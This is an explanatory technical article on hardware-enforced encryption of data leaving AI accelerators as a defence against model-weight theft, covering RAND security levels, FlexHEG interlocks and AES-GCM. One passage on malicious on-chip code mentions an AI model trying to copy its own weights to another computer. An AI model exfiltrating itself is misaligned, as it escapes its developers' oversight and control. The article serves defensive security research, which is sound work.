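# Enforced encryption of data leaving AI chips as a protection against theft of model weights

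## Model weights, AI chips and the ways data leaves them

Enforced encryption is a proposed rule that an AI chip, or a component sealed in with it, must encrypt a model's weights before sending them out, and that only approved devices or parties may hold the keys. The rule is meant to make a stolen copy useless, even to a thief who controls the computer around the chip. Nobody sells the whole mechanism yet, but cloud companies offer parts of it as confidential computing, for customers who want to hide their data from the company that runs the machines.

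### What the weights are

A large language model computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, most of them multiplications of big tables of numbers. The order and layout of the operations is the model's architecture, and the numbers in the tables are its weights. Training produces the weights through a very large number of small adjustments as the model processes its training data. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model.

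*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB). Storing them at 8 bits each would halve that. A 2 TB file is awkward to send over a network unnoticed, but it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

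The architecture contains much less information than the weights, and is harder to keep secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, points out that an engineer can memorise the architecture and that many more people need to know it. This is partly why RAND and most later work on the subject concentrate on the weights.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model costs less than half a cent. These are prices from the first half of 2024. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

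A thief also escapes the developer's supervision, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers, but not how someone uses a copy elsewhere. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. If someone uses a stolen model to do something terrible, Nevo thinks it hardly matters that the company has a better one a few months later. He accepts that a model's age matters more in economic competition between countries, though even there he thinks a theft could be worth years.

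Outsiders can also imitate a model without taking its weights, through distillation, in which they collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them. Developers have been making this harder. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's latest risk assessment, relays Anthropic's reasoning that tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, because the other routes become harder. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, add that a frontier model's value increasingly lies in the research it does inside the company, which gives rival states a reason to want the model itself and not just access to it.

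RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

### Who might try, and how far current defences reach

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and an armed break-in. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. People in the field now commonly use these terms.

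| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Encryption of stored weights, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate-effort or untargeted attempts | Encryption of weights whenever they travel |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
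| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Insider threats first appear at SL3, and Nevo uses a simple calculation to show how serious they are. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the company faces nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak.

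In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Its experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but very little about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although it was not yet ready for production.

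The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit with participants from the leading laboratories, has since tried to write a specification for the top level, SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The goal is for laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Laboratories are well short of that. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had built its protections to stop most non-state attackers. It put state attackers with novel exploits out of scope, along with "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. One of the ten controls it lists is an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A 2 TB file takes under three minutes to transfer at 100 gigabits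 per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is long enough that somebody may notice.

According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in August that all frontier developers, itself included, were still unable to stop state attackers of this kind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening the company's internal systems. Anthropic has built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, however, it had written that it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

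A laboratory's own security practices may not be enough to protect its weights, since other firms own much of the hardware. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at best as secure as the firms whose computers hold them. It alleges that Anthropic had promised robustness against corporate spies at those firms and probably lacked it. Anthropic's deputy security chief left a note on the post, and the charge remains an allegation. The general point is hard to dispute, and it is the reason to look for protection in the chip as well as in the building around it.

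### From storage to the processor and back out

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google designs its own, the TPU. *Part II* of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) design proposal (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how these chips are set up in a data center, in enough detail to trace where the weights go.

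The 2 TB model starts as a file on storage servers. To load it, the servers send the file across the data center's network to a host, an ordinary computer with a general-purpose processor (CPU) that controls several accelerators. The host passes the weights over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, to the accelerator, which stores them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside its processor. Nvidia's H100, which many developers used to train their 2023 and 2024 models, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. A 2 TB model therefore needs at least 25 H100s, and in practice more, because the chips also need room for working data.

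The processor's cores do the arithmetic. They draw on a very fast memory on the chip, which has room for only tens of megabytes, too little for all the weights. The chip therefore fetches a slice of the weights from HBM, multiplies it with the data being processed, discards it and fetches the next.

Because the model is spread over many chips, they have to exchange results constantly. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators do this over the company's NVLink connections. The NVLink switches sit in separate trays, so data sent from one chip to another passes through a third device. Racks communicate with each other through network cards and a backend network. A separate frontend network connects them to the internet and to the storage where developers keep saved copies of the weights. Operators also use a management network to monitor the hardware through a small controller on each server.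 An attacker might listen at any of these points.

For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 TB per second between the processor and HBM, 900 GB per second over NVLink and 128 GB per second over PCIe. Newer chips are faster. The speeds fall steeply with distance from the processor, which affects how difficult each link is to encrypt. The PCIe figure counts both directions, so about 64 GB can leave the chip each second. Even at that speed, a thief could copy the entire memory of an H100 to the host in little more than a second.

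Weights also leave accelerators for legitimate reasons, so a chip cannot just block them. The clearest example is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the state of training. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Without recent checkpoints, Meta would have lost days or weeks of work each time.

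### Encryption, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants to send its weight file to one accelerator in a cloud company's data center, but trusts neither the network nor the company's staff.

The simplest tool is **symmetric encryption**, which uses a single key to scramble and unscramble data. The laboratory picks a random 256-bit key and encrypts the file (the plaintext) with AES, the standard cipher. The result, called ciphertext, looks like noise to anyone without the key. AES is fast enough to encrypt terabytes of data. But the accelerator needs the same key to decrypt the file, and the laboratory cannot send that key unencrypted.

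**Public-key encryption** solves this with a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the matching private key can decrypt the result. The accelerator keeps a private key inside its circuits and gives out the public one. The laboratory encrypts its 256-bit AES key with the accelerator's public key and sends the result along with the file. Public-key encryption is far too slow for the file, so practical systems use it for the short AES key and encrypt the file with AES. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for links between accelerators combines the two methods in the same way.

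**Authenticated encryption** keeps data secret and also lets the receiver detect whether someone on the network has altered the ciphertext, which encryption for secrecy alone does not. The usual form, AES-GCM, attaches a short tag that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the key. If even one bit changes in transit, the tag no longer matches and the accelerator rejects the data. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a different number, called a nonce, because even a single repeat can let an attacker work out secret key material.

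So far the laboratory has assumed that the public key belongs to an accelerator, but it might belong to a cloud employee's laptop. To rule this out, the manufacturer places a secret in each chip, called a **root of trust**, on which every later check depends. In the example, the secret is a private key unique to that chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it with a signed certificate. (A private key produces a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can verify.) The laboratory checks the certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine.

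A genuine chip can still run hostile software, so the laboratory uses **attestation** to check what code the chip has loaded. As the chip starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of code it loads, then signs the list of fingerprints with a key that traces back to the root of trust. The laboratory releases the AES key only if the fingerprints match the ones it expects. This fails if the chip's private key leaks, because a thief could then sign any list.

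**Confidential computing** combines these pieces. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it as protecting data "in use" by computing inside a hardware-based trusted execution environment that can attest to what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use this definition. The environment is an isolated part of the machine. The host's operating system can start and stop the job but cannot read its memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools that would otherwise expose what happens inside. In the example, the cloud company carries the laboratory's file to the accelerator but cannot open it. The major cloud companies sell versions of confidential computing for CPUs, and Nvidia supports it on its recent GPUs.

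### Where the weights must be readable

Weights encrypted with AES must still be decrypted before the model can run. Running a model means multiplying its weights with other numbers, and AES is designed to leave no arithmetical relation between plaintext and ciphertext, so multiplying the ciphertext gives meaningless results. Homomorphic encryption does allow calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require, and they treat full decryption as unavoidable.

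The design determines how much of the machine then holds plaintext. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes environments that encrypt data on its way into memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it, which is how confidential computing works on CPUs. On accelerators, the area holding plaintext is typically larger. Thiergart and colleagues treat data as unencrypted in both the cores and the accelerator's memory during computation, so they want protection against physical tampering around both. They also note that commercial products exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

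Even if the laboratory keeps its weights encrypted on the storage server, on the network and across PCIe, they are held as plaintext in HBM, tens of gigabytes per chip, for as long as the model runs. Software on the accelerator can copy any part of that memory out over PCIe or NVLink. On an ordinary chip, the operator's configuration of the machine determines whether that copy is encrypted when it leaves.

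## What enforced encryption means and the argument for it

Enforced encryption takes the choice of whether to encrypt away from the operator. Outbound data is everything that leaves an accelerator and its memory. If someone could recover any of the weights from outbound data, the hardware must either encrypt that data under one of a set of specified keys or block it. The operator cannot turn this rule off by installing other software, changing a setting or using administrator rights.

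The specified keys determine who can read the encrypted data, and the definition leaves open who chooses the keys. The same chip could encrypt a model for a single rack in one laboratory, for every chip of its kind in the world, or for a regulator.

The operator is whoever runs the machine, which may be a cloud company or the laboratory itself. A laboratory may want a protection that its own engineers cannot switch off, because an intruder who takes over an engineer's account can switch off anything the engineer can.

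Someone must still be able to fix bugs and change the rule. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the overview volume of the FlexHEG proposal, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider rule-setters ranging "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". If the owner alone can change the rule, the encryption binds the cloud company and any thief who lacks the owner's update key, but not the owner. The overview also describes an intermediate option, a binding commitment, in which the owner puts the chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot revoke it early, and outsiders can verify this.

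### How it differs from related protections

Disk encryption protects the file on the storage server. The server decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it, so disk encryption stops someone who steals the drive but does little against someone who has logged in. It also does not protect the copy in the accelerator's memory.

Confidential computing is much closer to enforced encryption, because it already encrypts some outbound data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes processors that have keys fused into the hardware and encrypt data on its way to memory. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) call FlexHEG "an improved and extended form of confidential computing".

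The owner of a workload chooses confidential computing to protect it from the host, but the laboratory's own code, running inside the protected environment, can still send the weights anywhere in plaintext. Under enforced encryption, the hardware encrypts the weights even if the laboratory has approved the code that exports them.

A developer can also encrypt weights for one particular device before shipping them. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for accelerators outside data centers, the developer ships each model with its own AES key, which only the target device can unlock. This protects the weights on their way into the device, but the hardware doesn't require it, so the developer chooses whether to encrypt each model.

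An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave, whatever the data contains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a connection to the outside that is just wide enough for a model's answers. At 1 megabit per second, a 2 TB model would take about six months to leave, but the thief would then have a working copy. With enforced encryption, the thief might take the whole file in minutes but be unable to use it.

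Enforced encryption and bandwidth limits can work together. One rule in the interim report limits how fast a small cluster can exchange data with the outside, but exempts data that only that cluster can decrypt, so the operator can still make fast backups.

Other researchers have tried to make the model work only on certain hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) assume that the thief already has the weights. One of their locks scrambles the weights using a fingerprint of the chip, which they obtain by counting the clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. The fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and some chips of the same design share it. A stronger lock uses physical irregularities in a chip's memory cells, which provide enough randomness for an AES key. The researchers state that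 none of their locks provides security on its own.

According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the chip company Taalas goes furthest in this direction by building the weights of one model permanently into a chip's circuits. This can suit a finished model but not one in training, because training keeps changing the weights.

### Where the idea comes from

David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, developed the original concept of FlexHEG. He envisioned chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone.

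*Memo* (version 1.2, August 2024), an appeal to funders and engineers, lists seven such rules that the chips could enforce. Most of them limit or check how people train models. The last is to encrypt weights in a way that "only allows them to be used on (specific) other flexHEG-capable devices". The memo also requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" while keeping the chip in working order, even through sophisticated physical tampering.

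*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published in summer 2024, lists the related unsolved question of how to ensure that a model's code and weights run only on approved chips.

The interim report of 23 August 2024 states the rule most clearly. If a developer has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, a secure processor next to the chip could block every export of the weights except in a form that only other FlexHEG chips can decrypt. Petrie and colleagues had two uses in mind. A company could release a model to the public by letting every FlexHEG chip decrypt it, and the chips would keep its safeguards in place. They expected companies more commonly to let only specific chips belonging to partners or customers decrypt the model, mainly to make theft harder.

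The 2025 overview keeps the rule in similar words, saying that the chip would have to encrypt the weights "before they can be moved off the flexHEG device". But Petrie and colleagues had by then concluded that parts of Dalrymple's vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. For example, a chip cannot observe malicious intent, so it cannot enforce every rule that governments might want. Encrypting weights is easier in this respect because the chip does not have to judge anyone's intent.

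*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a workshop in August 2024. It proposes "encryption of all outbound interconnect traffic from high-performance AI chips", mainly to limit how many chips people can join into one large cluster. Whoever hands out the decryption keys would control which chips can work together. Protecting the weights from eavesdroppers is an additional benefit. The encryption would cover all data on the links between chips, whether or not it has anything to do with weights.

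*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a plan for a "pause button" on large training runs, calls the rule model locking. The chips would by default encrypt "any transfer of weight shards off of the chip", where a shard is the part of the weights that one chip holds. An oversight body would control the keys and release them only after assessing the model. Until then, researchers could train and test the model but not deploy it elsewhere.

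The proposals use the same mechanism against different opponents. A company that encrypts a model for its customers' chips is mostly worried about thieves. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop the developer from releasing a model too early.

The memo expressed hope that a concerted effort would produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) still repeats an estimate that the technology might need "several years", and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most hardware still lacks full on-chip governance functions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for hardware-enforced protection of weights in settings, such as national security work, where existing trusted execution environments are not secure enough.

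### The argument in five premises

In what follows, the gate is the component that applies the rule, and an approved device is one that holds a specified key. The argument for enforced encryption then has five premises:

1. Nothing leaves the protected boundary except through the gate.
2. The gate encrypts every transfer from which someone could recover the weights.
3. Only approved devices hold the keys.
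4. Every approved device obeys the same rule.
5. Nobody can open or deceive the hardware.

Therefore a thief obtains only ciphertext.

The argument works like a proof by induction. Suppose that, at the start, readable weights exist only inside one approved device. Any copy that leaves must pass through the device's gate, which encrypts it so that only other approved devices can decrypt it. Those devices have gates too, so the same is true of every copy they send. However often the weights move, they are readable only inside approved devices, and nobody can reach inside to read them. Guessing a 256-bit key would take about 10^51 years on average, even at a billion billion guesses per second.

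Enforced encryption does not protect readable copies of the weights that already exist outside the chips. A laboratory that trains a model from scratch on chips that enforce encryption has no such copies. If the laboratory trained the model on ordinary hardware, a readable copy may still be on an old server.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, an H100 with a gate on its PCIe connection but none on NVLink would leak everything through NVLink. A gate that encrypted only files labelled as weights would not stop a thief who changed the label or sent the weights in small pieces among other data. If the host computer kept a copy of the key, anyone who controlled the host could decrypt whatever the gate had encrypted.

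If even one ordinary GPU got onto the list of approved devices, it could decrypt the weights it received and pass them on in plaintext. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each chip encrypts its traffic with a single key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips at once. A compromised recipient could therefore also read what the sender sends to the others.

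A thief can sometimes deceive the hardware instead of opening it. For example, a forged certificate might let them pass off a laptop as an approved device. Among attackers who do try to open the hardware, Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert ones, who want to avoid detection, from overt ones, who do not care. A casing that shows damage afterwards may deter covert attackers. But nobody can take back stolen weights, so against an overt attacker the hardware has to erase its data and keys before the attacker reaches them.

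The conclusion follows from the premises and the starting point, so whether the rule works depends on whether anyone can build and run hardware for which they are true.

### Six ways to go after the weights

Suppose such hardware exists and all five premises hold. A laboratory has trained its 2 TB model on approved chips and now runs it on other approved chips in a cloud company's data center.

**A network eavesdropper** taps a cable or switch between the chips. The rule stops the eavesdropper from reading any of the data, since only ciphertext travels between the chips, but they can still see how much data flows and when. Ordinary link encryption would achieve the same if the operator turned it on everywhere, so the rule adds relatively little here beyond the certainty that every link is encrypted.

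A cloud administrator who controls the host computer can order the accelerator to copy its memory over PCIe. This could yield plaintext weights within seconds on an ordinary chip, but a chip with enforced encryption sends ciphertext, and no setting on the host changes that. Confidential computing also protects against the administrator, but only if the laboratory uses it and checks the attestation properly. Enforced encryption does not depend on the laboratory taking these steps.

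**A thief who takes a server** can't read the model's weights from it, because the accelerators' memory loses its contents without power, the drives hold only ciphertext, and the private keys are sealed inside the chips. But the stolen chips are still approved devices, so a thief who also has the encrypted model file and enough chips whose keys open it could run the model without seeing its weights. For this model, that means at least 25 H100s, or four servers with eight each. FlexHEG's designers suggest a separate rule that would help, under which a chip stops working unless it receives an authorised update at regular intervals, for example every three months.

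The rule adds most to confidential computing when there is **malicious code on the chip**. Suppose an attacker hides a few lines in a software library, and the laboratory approves the library without noticing them. The code then passes attestation and runs inside the protected environment with full access to the plaintext weights. Confidential computing does not stop the code from sending the weights out. Under enforced encryption, the gate encrypts them as they leave, and the code cannot prevent this because the gate sits outside the part of the chip that the code can control. The same applies to an AI model that tries to copy its own weights to another computer. However, this protection depends heavily on the second premise. Code that can read the weights can also disguise them, for example as ordinary answers to users, and the argument requires the gate to catch every disguise.

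**An employee with approved access** can run jobs on the weights but cannot take away a readable copy. This changes Nevo's estimate of insider risk, in which 50 people with access, each 98% likely to be honest, create a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. Suppose instead that nobody can read the weights directly, and that adding a device to the approved list requires signatures from two of three managers. If each manager is also 98% likely to be honest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.12%. Those two could still only send the weights to another device that obeys the rule, though they could then run the model there without the company's supervision. An ordinary employee can still misuse the model where it is, for instance by training it to ignore its safeguards, unless other controls prevent that.

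**Whether an owner can pass the weights on** depends on who controls the keys. If the laboratory chooses the approved devices, it can share the model with any partner who has suitable chips, and the rule only stops the partner from passing on a readable copy. If an outside body chooses them, the laboratory needs that body's consent to share the model and cannot publish the weights for use on ordinary computers. Model locking is meant to impose these limits, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory can still misuse the model internally, on the chips where it already runs.

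## How a chip could be made to encrypt what it sends out

The first premise is that data can leave the protected boundary only through the gate. This is harder or easier to achieve depending on where designers draw the boundary, because that determines how many exits the gate has to cover and how fast data moves through them.

### Drawing the boundary

If the boundary encloses only the processor, the gate has to encrypt everything the cores write to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and decrypt it when they read it back. If the boundary also encloses the memory, that traffic stays inside, and the gate only has to handle the slower external links.

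Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate what the difference costs. AES with a 256-bit key scrambles data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or some 50 operations per byte, and the authentication tag adds about half as much again. That makes 75 operations per byte, so encryption would use this share of an H100's arithmetic capacity:

share = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15)

Encrypting the H100's 3 TB per second of memory traffic would take about 11% of the 8-bit operations the chip can perform in a second. Encrypting NVLink traffic would take 3%, and PCIe traffic 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could probably do the work more efficiently, but encrypting memory would still take several times the resources of encrypting the links. The gap between memory and NVLink bandwidth has also widened since the H100. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin, its newest generation, lists 22 TB per second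 for memory and 3.6 TB per second for NVLink, a ratio of about six, compared with about three for the H100.

Putting the memory inside the boundary is therefore much cheaper, and most designs do so. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues places all of the accelerator's memory in the tamper-proof enclosure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent analysis of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), describes a similar boundary in Nvidia's confidential computing, which treats the PCIe connection as untrusted but relies on the packaging to protect the memory. HBM sits in the same package as the processor, under several protective layers, and an attacker who cuts the package open to probe it is likely to ruin the chip.

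The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for servers, has memory chips outside the processor. Nvidia (2025) states in the release notes for its confidential computing software that the card encrypts data moving between the processor and these chips. Encrypting memory traffic is therefore possible, though this card uses a different kind of memory from the HBM in the largest accelerators.

Designers could also draw the boundary around a whole rack. NVLink would then lie inside it, and data would leave mainly through the network cards. In a Rubin rack, these carry 1.6 terabits (0.2 TB) per second for each GPU, about a ninth of what the GPU can send over NVLink. The gate would have far less data to handle, but someone would have to seal and guard the entire rack, including its cooling pipes and every part that might need replacing.

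### One block of data on its way out

Suppose an accelerator is sending half a megabyte of weights to another accelerator over NVLink. On an ordinary chip, the data goes into a buffer, a small holding area in front of the link, and then straight onto the wire. The design that Petrie and Aarne favour puts an interlock at this point, on the only data path in and out of the accelerator. A small auditable chip called the guarantee processor applies the rules and controls the interlock.

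The block now takes a longer route:

1. The accelerator writes the block into the buffer and names a destination.
2. The guarantee processor, which can read the buffer, applies its rule. It can have the block encrypted, let it through as it is, or stop it.
3. An encryption engine turns the block into ciphertext, using a key that the guarantee processor has loaded. The accelerator itself never holds this key.
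4. The link carries the ciphertext to the other accelerator's interlock, which checks the tag, decrypts the block and passes it on.

A chip has little time to check data as it leaves. An H100 can send about 450 GB per second over NVLink, or half a megabyte in little more than a microsecond. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor with roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of its 192 groups of cores. A processor of that size could inspect samples of the traffic but not all of it, so in their protocol it makes most of its decisions beforehand. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, the guarantee processors exchange keys for those connections, and the engines then encrypt everything that passes, with no separate decision for each block. A rule that depends on what each block contains would be much harder to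 apply at this speed.

An advantage of the interlock is that auditors don't have to understand or trust the inside of a proprietary accelerator if they know that everything it sends passes through a component they have checked. Petrie and Aarne also mention a version that is easier to build, in which the interlock reads the buffer but leaves encryption to other hardware. This would be enough for monitoring, but for enforced encryption someone would also have to show that the other hardware cannot skip encrypting the data.

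All of this assumes that data can leave the chip only through the interlock, but modern accelerators have many other ways out. Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA lets other devices, such as network cards, read a GPU's memory without going through the host's processor. Nvidia's release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Debugging tools can also leak data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that Nvidia's profiler, which programmers use to see where their code is slow, switches off its GPU tracing in confidential mode to keep protected memory from leaking. Nvidia also restricts the chip's fine-grained timers, because precise timings can reveal something about the data. A chip with enforced encryption would have to close these routes permanently.

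### AES-GCM on a fast link

The engine needs a cipher that can encrypt data as fast as the link carries it, and Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM. The "CM" stands for counter mode, which makes it fast.

AES by itself scrambles 16 bytes at a time. In counter mode, the engine never feeds the weights into AES at all. It feeds in a nonce (a number it uses for only one message) followed by a counter that goes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The output is a stream of random-looking bytes, the keystream. The engine then combines the keystream with the plaintext by XOR, an operation that flips each bit of the plaintext wherever the keystream has a 1:

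ciphertext block i = plaintext block i XOR AES(key, nonce, i)

The receiver has the same key and reads the nonce from the message, so it can produce the same keystream and XOR it with the encrypted data to recover the original.

Half a megabyte is about 33,000 of these 16-byte blocks. Since no block depends on the previous one, many circuits can encrypt them in parallel. And because the keystream does not depend on the data, the engine can compute it before the data arrives. It then only has to XOR each block with the keystream, which takes almost no time.

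The engine computes the authentication tag from the finished ciphertext, so the tag is ready only after the data has been encrypted. Hardware can send the data first and the tag a moment later. The receiver must then either hold the data until the tag arrives or start working on data that it may have to throw away.

The nonce needs more care than anything else in the scheme. If the engine uses the same nonce twice with the same key, it produces the same keystream twice. Someone who records both messages can XOR them, and the keystream cancels out:

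ciphertext A XOR ciphertext B = plaintext A XOR plaintext B

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper who knows one plaintext can compute the other. Malicious code on the accelerator could easily exploit this if it could choose the nonces. It would send a block of zeros, whose ciphertext is the keystream, and then send weights under the same nonce. Anyone listening on the link could decrypt them. Repeated nonces also help an attacker forge authentication tags. The interlock therefore has to count the nonces itself, out of reach of the accelerator's software, and make a new key if it loses count, for instance after a power cut. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each sender encrypts with its own key, which at least prevents two devices from accidentally using the same nonce with the same key.

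There are plenty of nonces. The standard length is 96 bits, which leaves 32 bits for the counter, enough for about 69 GB in one message. An H100's full memory is slightly too large for that, but in practice systems send much smaller pieces. Asad and Grunseid traced transfers from a B200 to its host and counted about 517 KB per piece. At that size, a 2 TB model would use some four million of the nearly 10^29 available nonces. Engineers still have to decide what happens if the nonces run out. Nvidia's release notes for the H100 list transfers failing once a copy engine has used up its nonces as a known issue. This is annoying for the customer, but a gate should fail this way, since the alternative is to repeat a nonce.

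For cases where the engine cannot keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest a protocol that needs less computation because it attaches genuine tags to only a random sample of blocks. An attacker who tampers with the data risks being detected, but all the data stays readable, so the protocol does not protect against theft.

### Where the interlock could sit

Petrie and Aarne name several places for an interlock. The bandwidths in the table are theirs, and mostly describe an H100.

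| Place | What passes through it | Security | Adding it to existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's die | Every external link, about 1 TB/s | Hardest to tamper with, but hard for outsiders to audit | Impossible |
| Chiplet in the same package | The same, if the die has no other exit | Strong; easier to audit | Needs a new package |
| Inside the HBM | All memory traffic, about 3 TB/s | Direct view of the weights | Needs a new kind of memory |
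| Network card | Traffic to the wider network, up to 0.1 TB/s per card | Weaker; an attacker can reach the links in front of it | Swap the card |
| Network switch | Traffic that has already left the chip | Weaker still, unless the links to the switch are inside the boundary | Swap the switch |

An interlock on the die is also safer in the supply chain, because the factory makes it together with the rest of the chip and nobody can divert accelerators before it is added. If the protection is on a separate chip, a thief or smuggler might obtain accelerators without it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that an accelerator will not run without its own guarantee processor. They still prefer a separate chip, since outsiders can audit it more easily and different accelerators can use the same design.

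Memory is an awkward place for the interlock. Chips with processors built into HBM are still only proposals, though the big memory makers are working on them. More fundamentally, the memory must supply weights to the cores in usable form, and it cannot then control whether the cores send them out over NVLink. An interlock in memory could observe a great deal, but it would need the processor's help to enforce anything on data leaving the chip.

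The main drawback of changing the accelerator is how long it takes. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to get a change into all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models. The total is roughly four to eight years from the day manufacturers start. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for the large data centers of 2027.

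This is why they find the network card promising. Current cards encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second and include general-purpose processors. Data center operators can replace the cards without changing the accelerator, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. Amazon's Nitro system also uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers and the machines they rent. However, large cloud companies have their own protocols and encryption for these networks, and replacing them would be possible but costly.

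But a network card can only encrypt traffic that passes through it. In an NVL72 rack, data moves between accelerators over NVLink, which bypasses the card. The 2 TB model would fit in the memory of eight Rubin GPUs, so the rack could load it once and run it without sending any weights through the card again. If the model is spread over all 72 GPUs, each holds about 28 GB and could send its part over NVLink in about 15 milliseconds. Building a device to tap NVLink is probably much harder than tapping an ordinary network, but the card would not protect the weights from such a device.

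The host computer can also bypass the network card by copying weights from the accelerator to a drive in one of the eight slots in each tray of the rack. A thief could then carry the drive away. A network-card interlock therefore satisfies the first premise only if the boundary includes the whole rack, with its switches, host processors and drives. The interlock must also cover every network card, including those on the frontend and management networks.

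### Doing it in firmware

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components, and it can be changed much more quickly than the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small processors on each GPU, and the one that manages the chip has access to everything on it, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne consider these processors a good place for the rules, because an attacker would struggle to interfere with signals that never leave the die.

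The chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the operator cannot install its own version without the rule. A further protection stops the operator from going back to an older version that lacked it. But the manufacturer has to cooperate, and outsiders would find it hard to verify what code on a proprietary chip does. An attacker with physical access might also get the chip to accept unsigned code by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. Firmware can direct an encryption engine, but on a link without one, it would have to encrypt in software, which would hardly keep up with NVLink.

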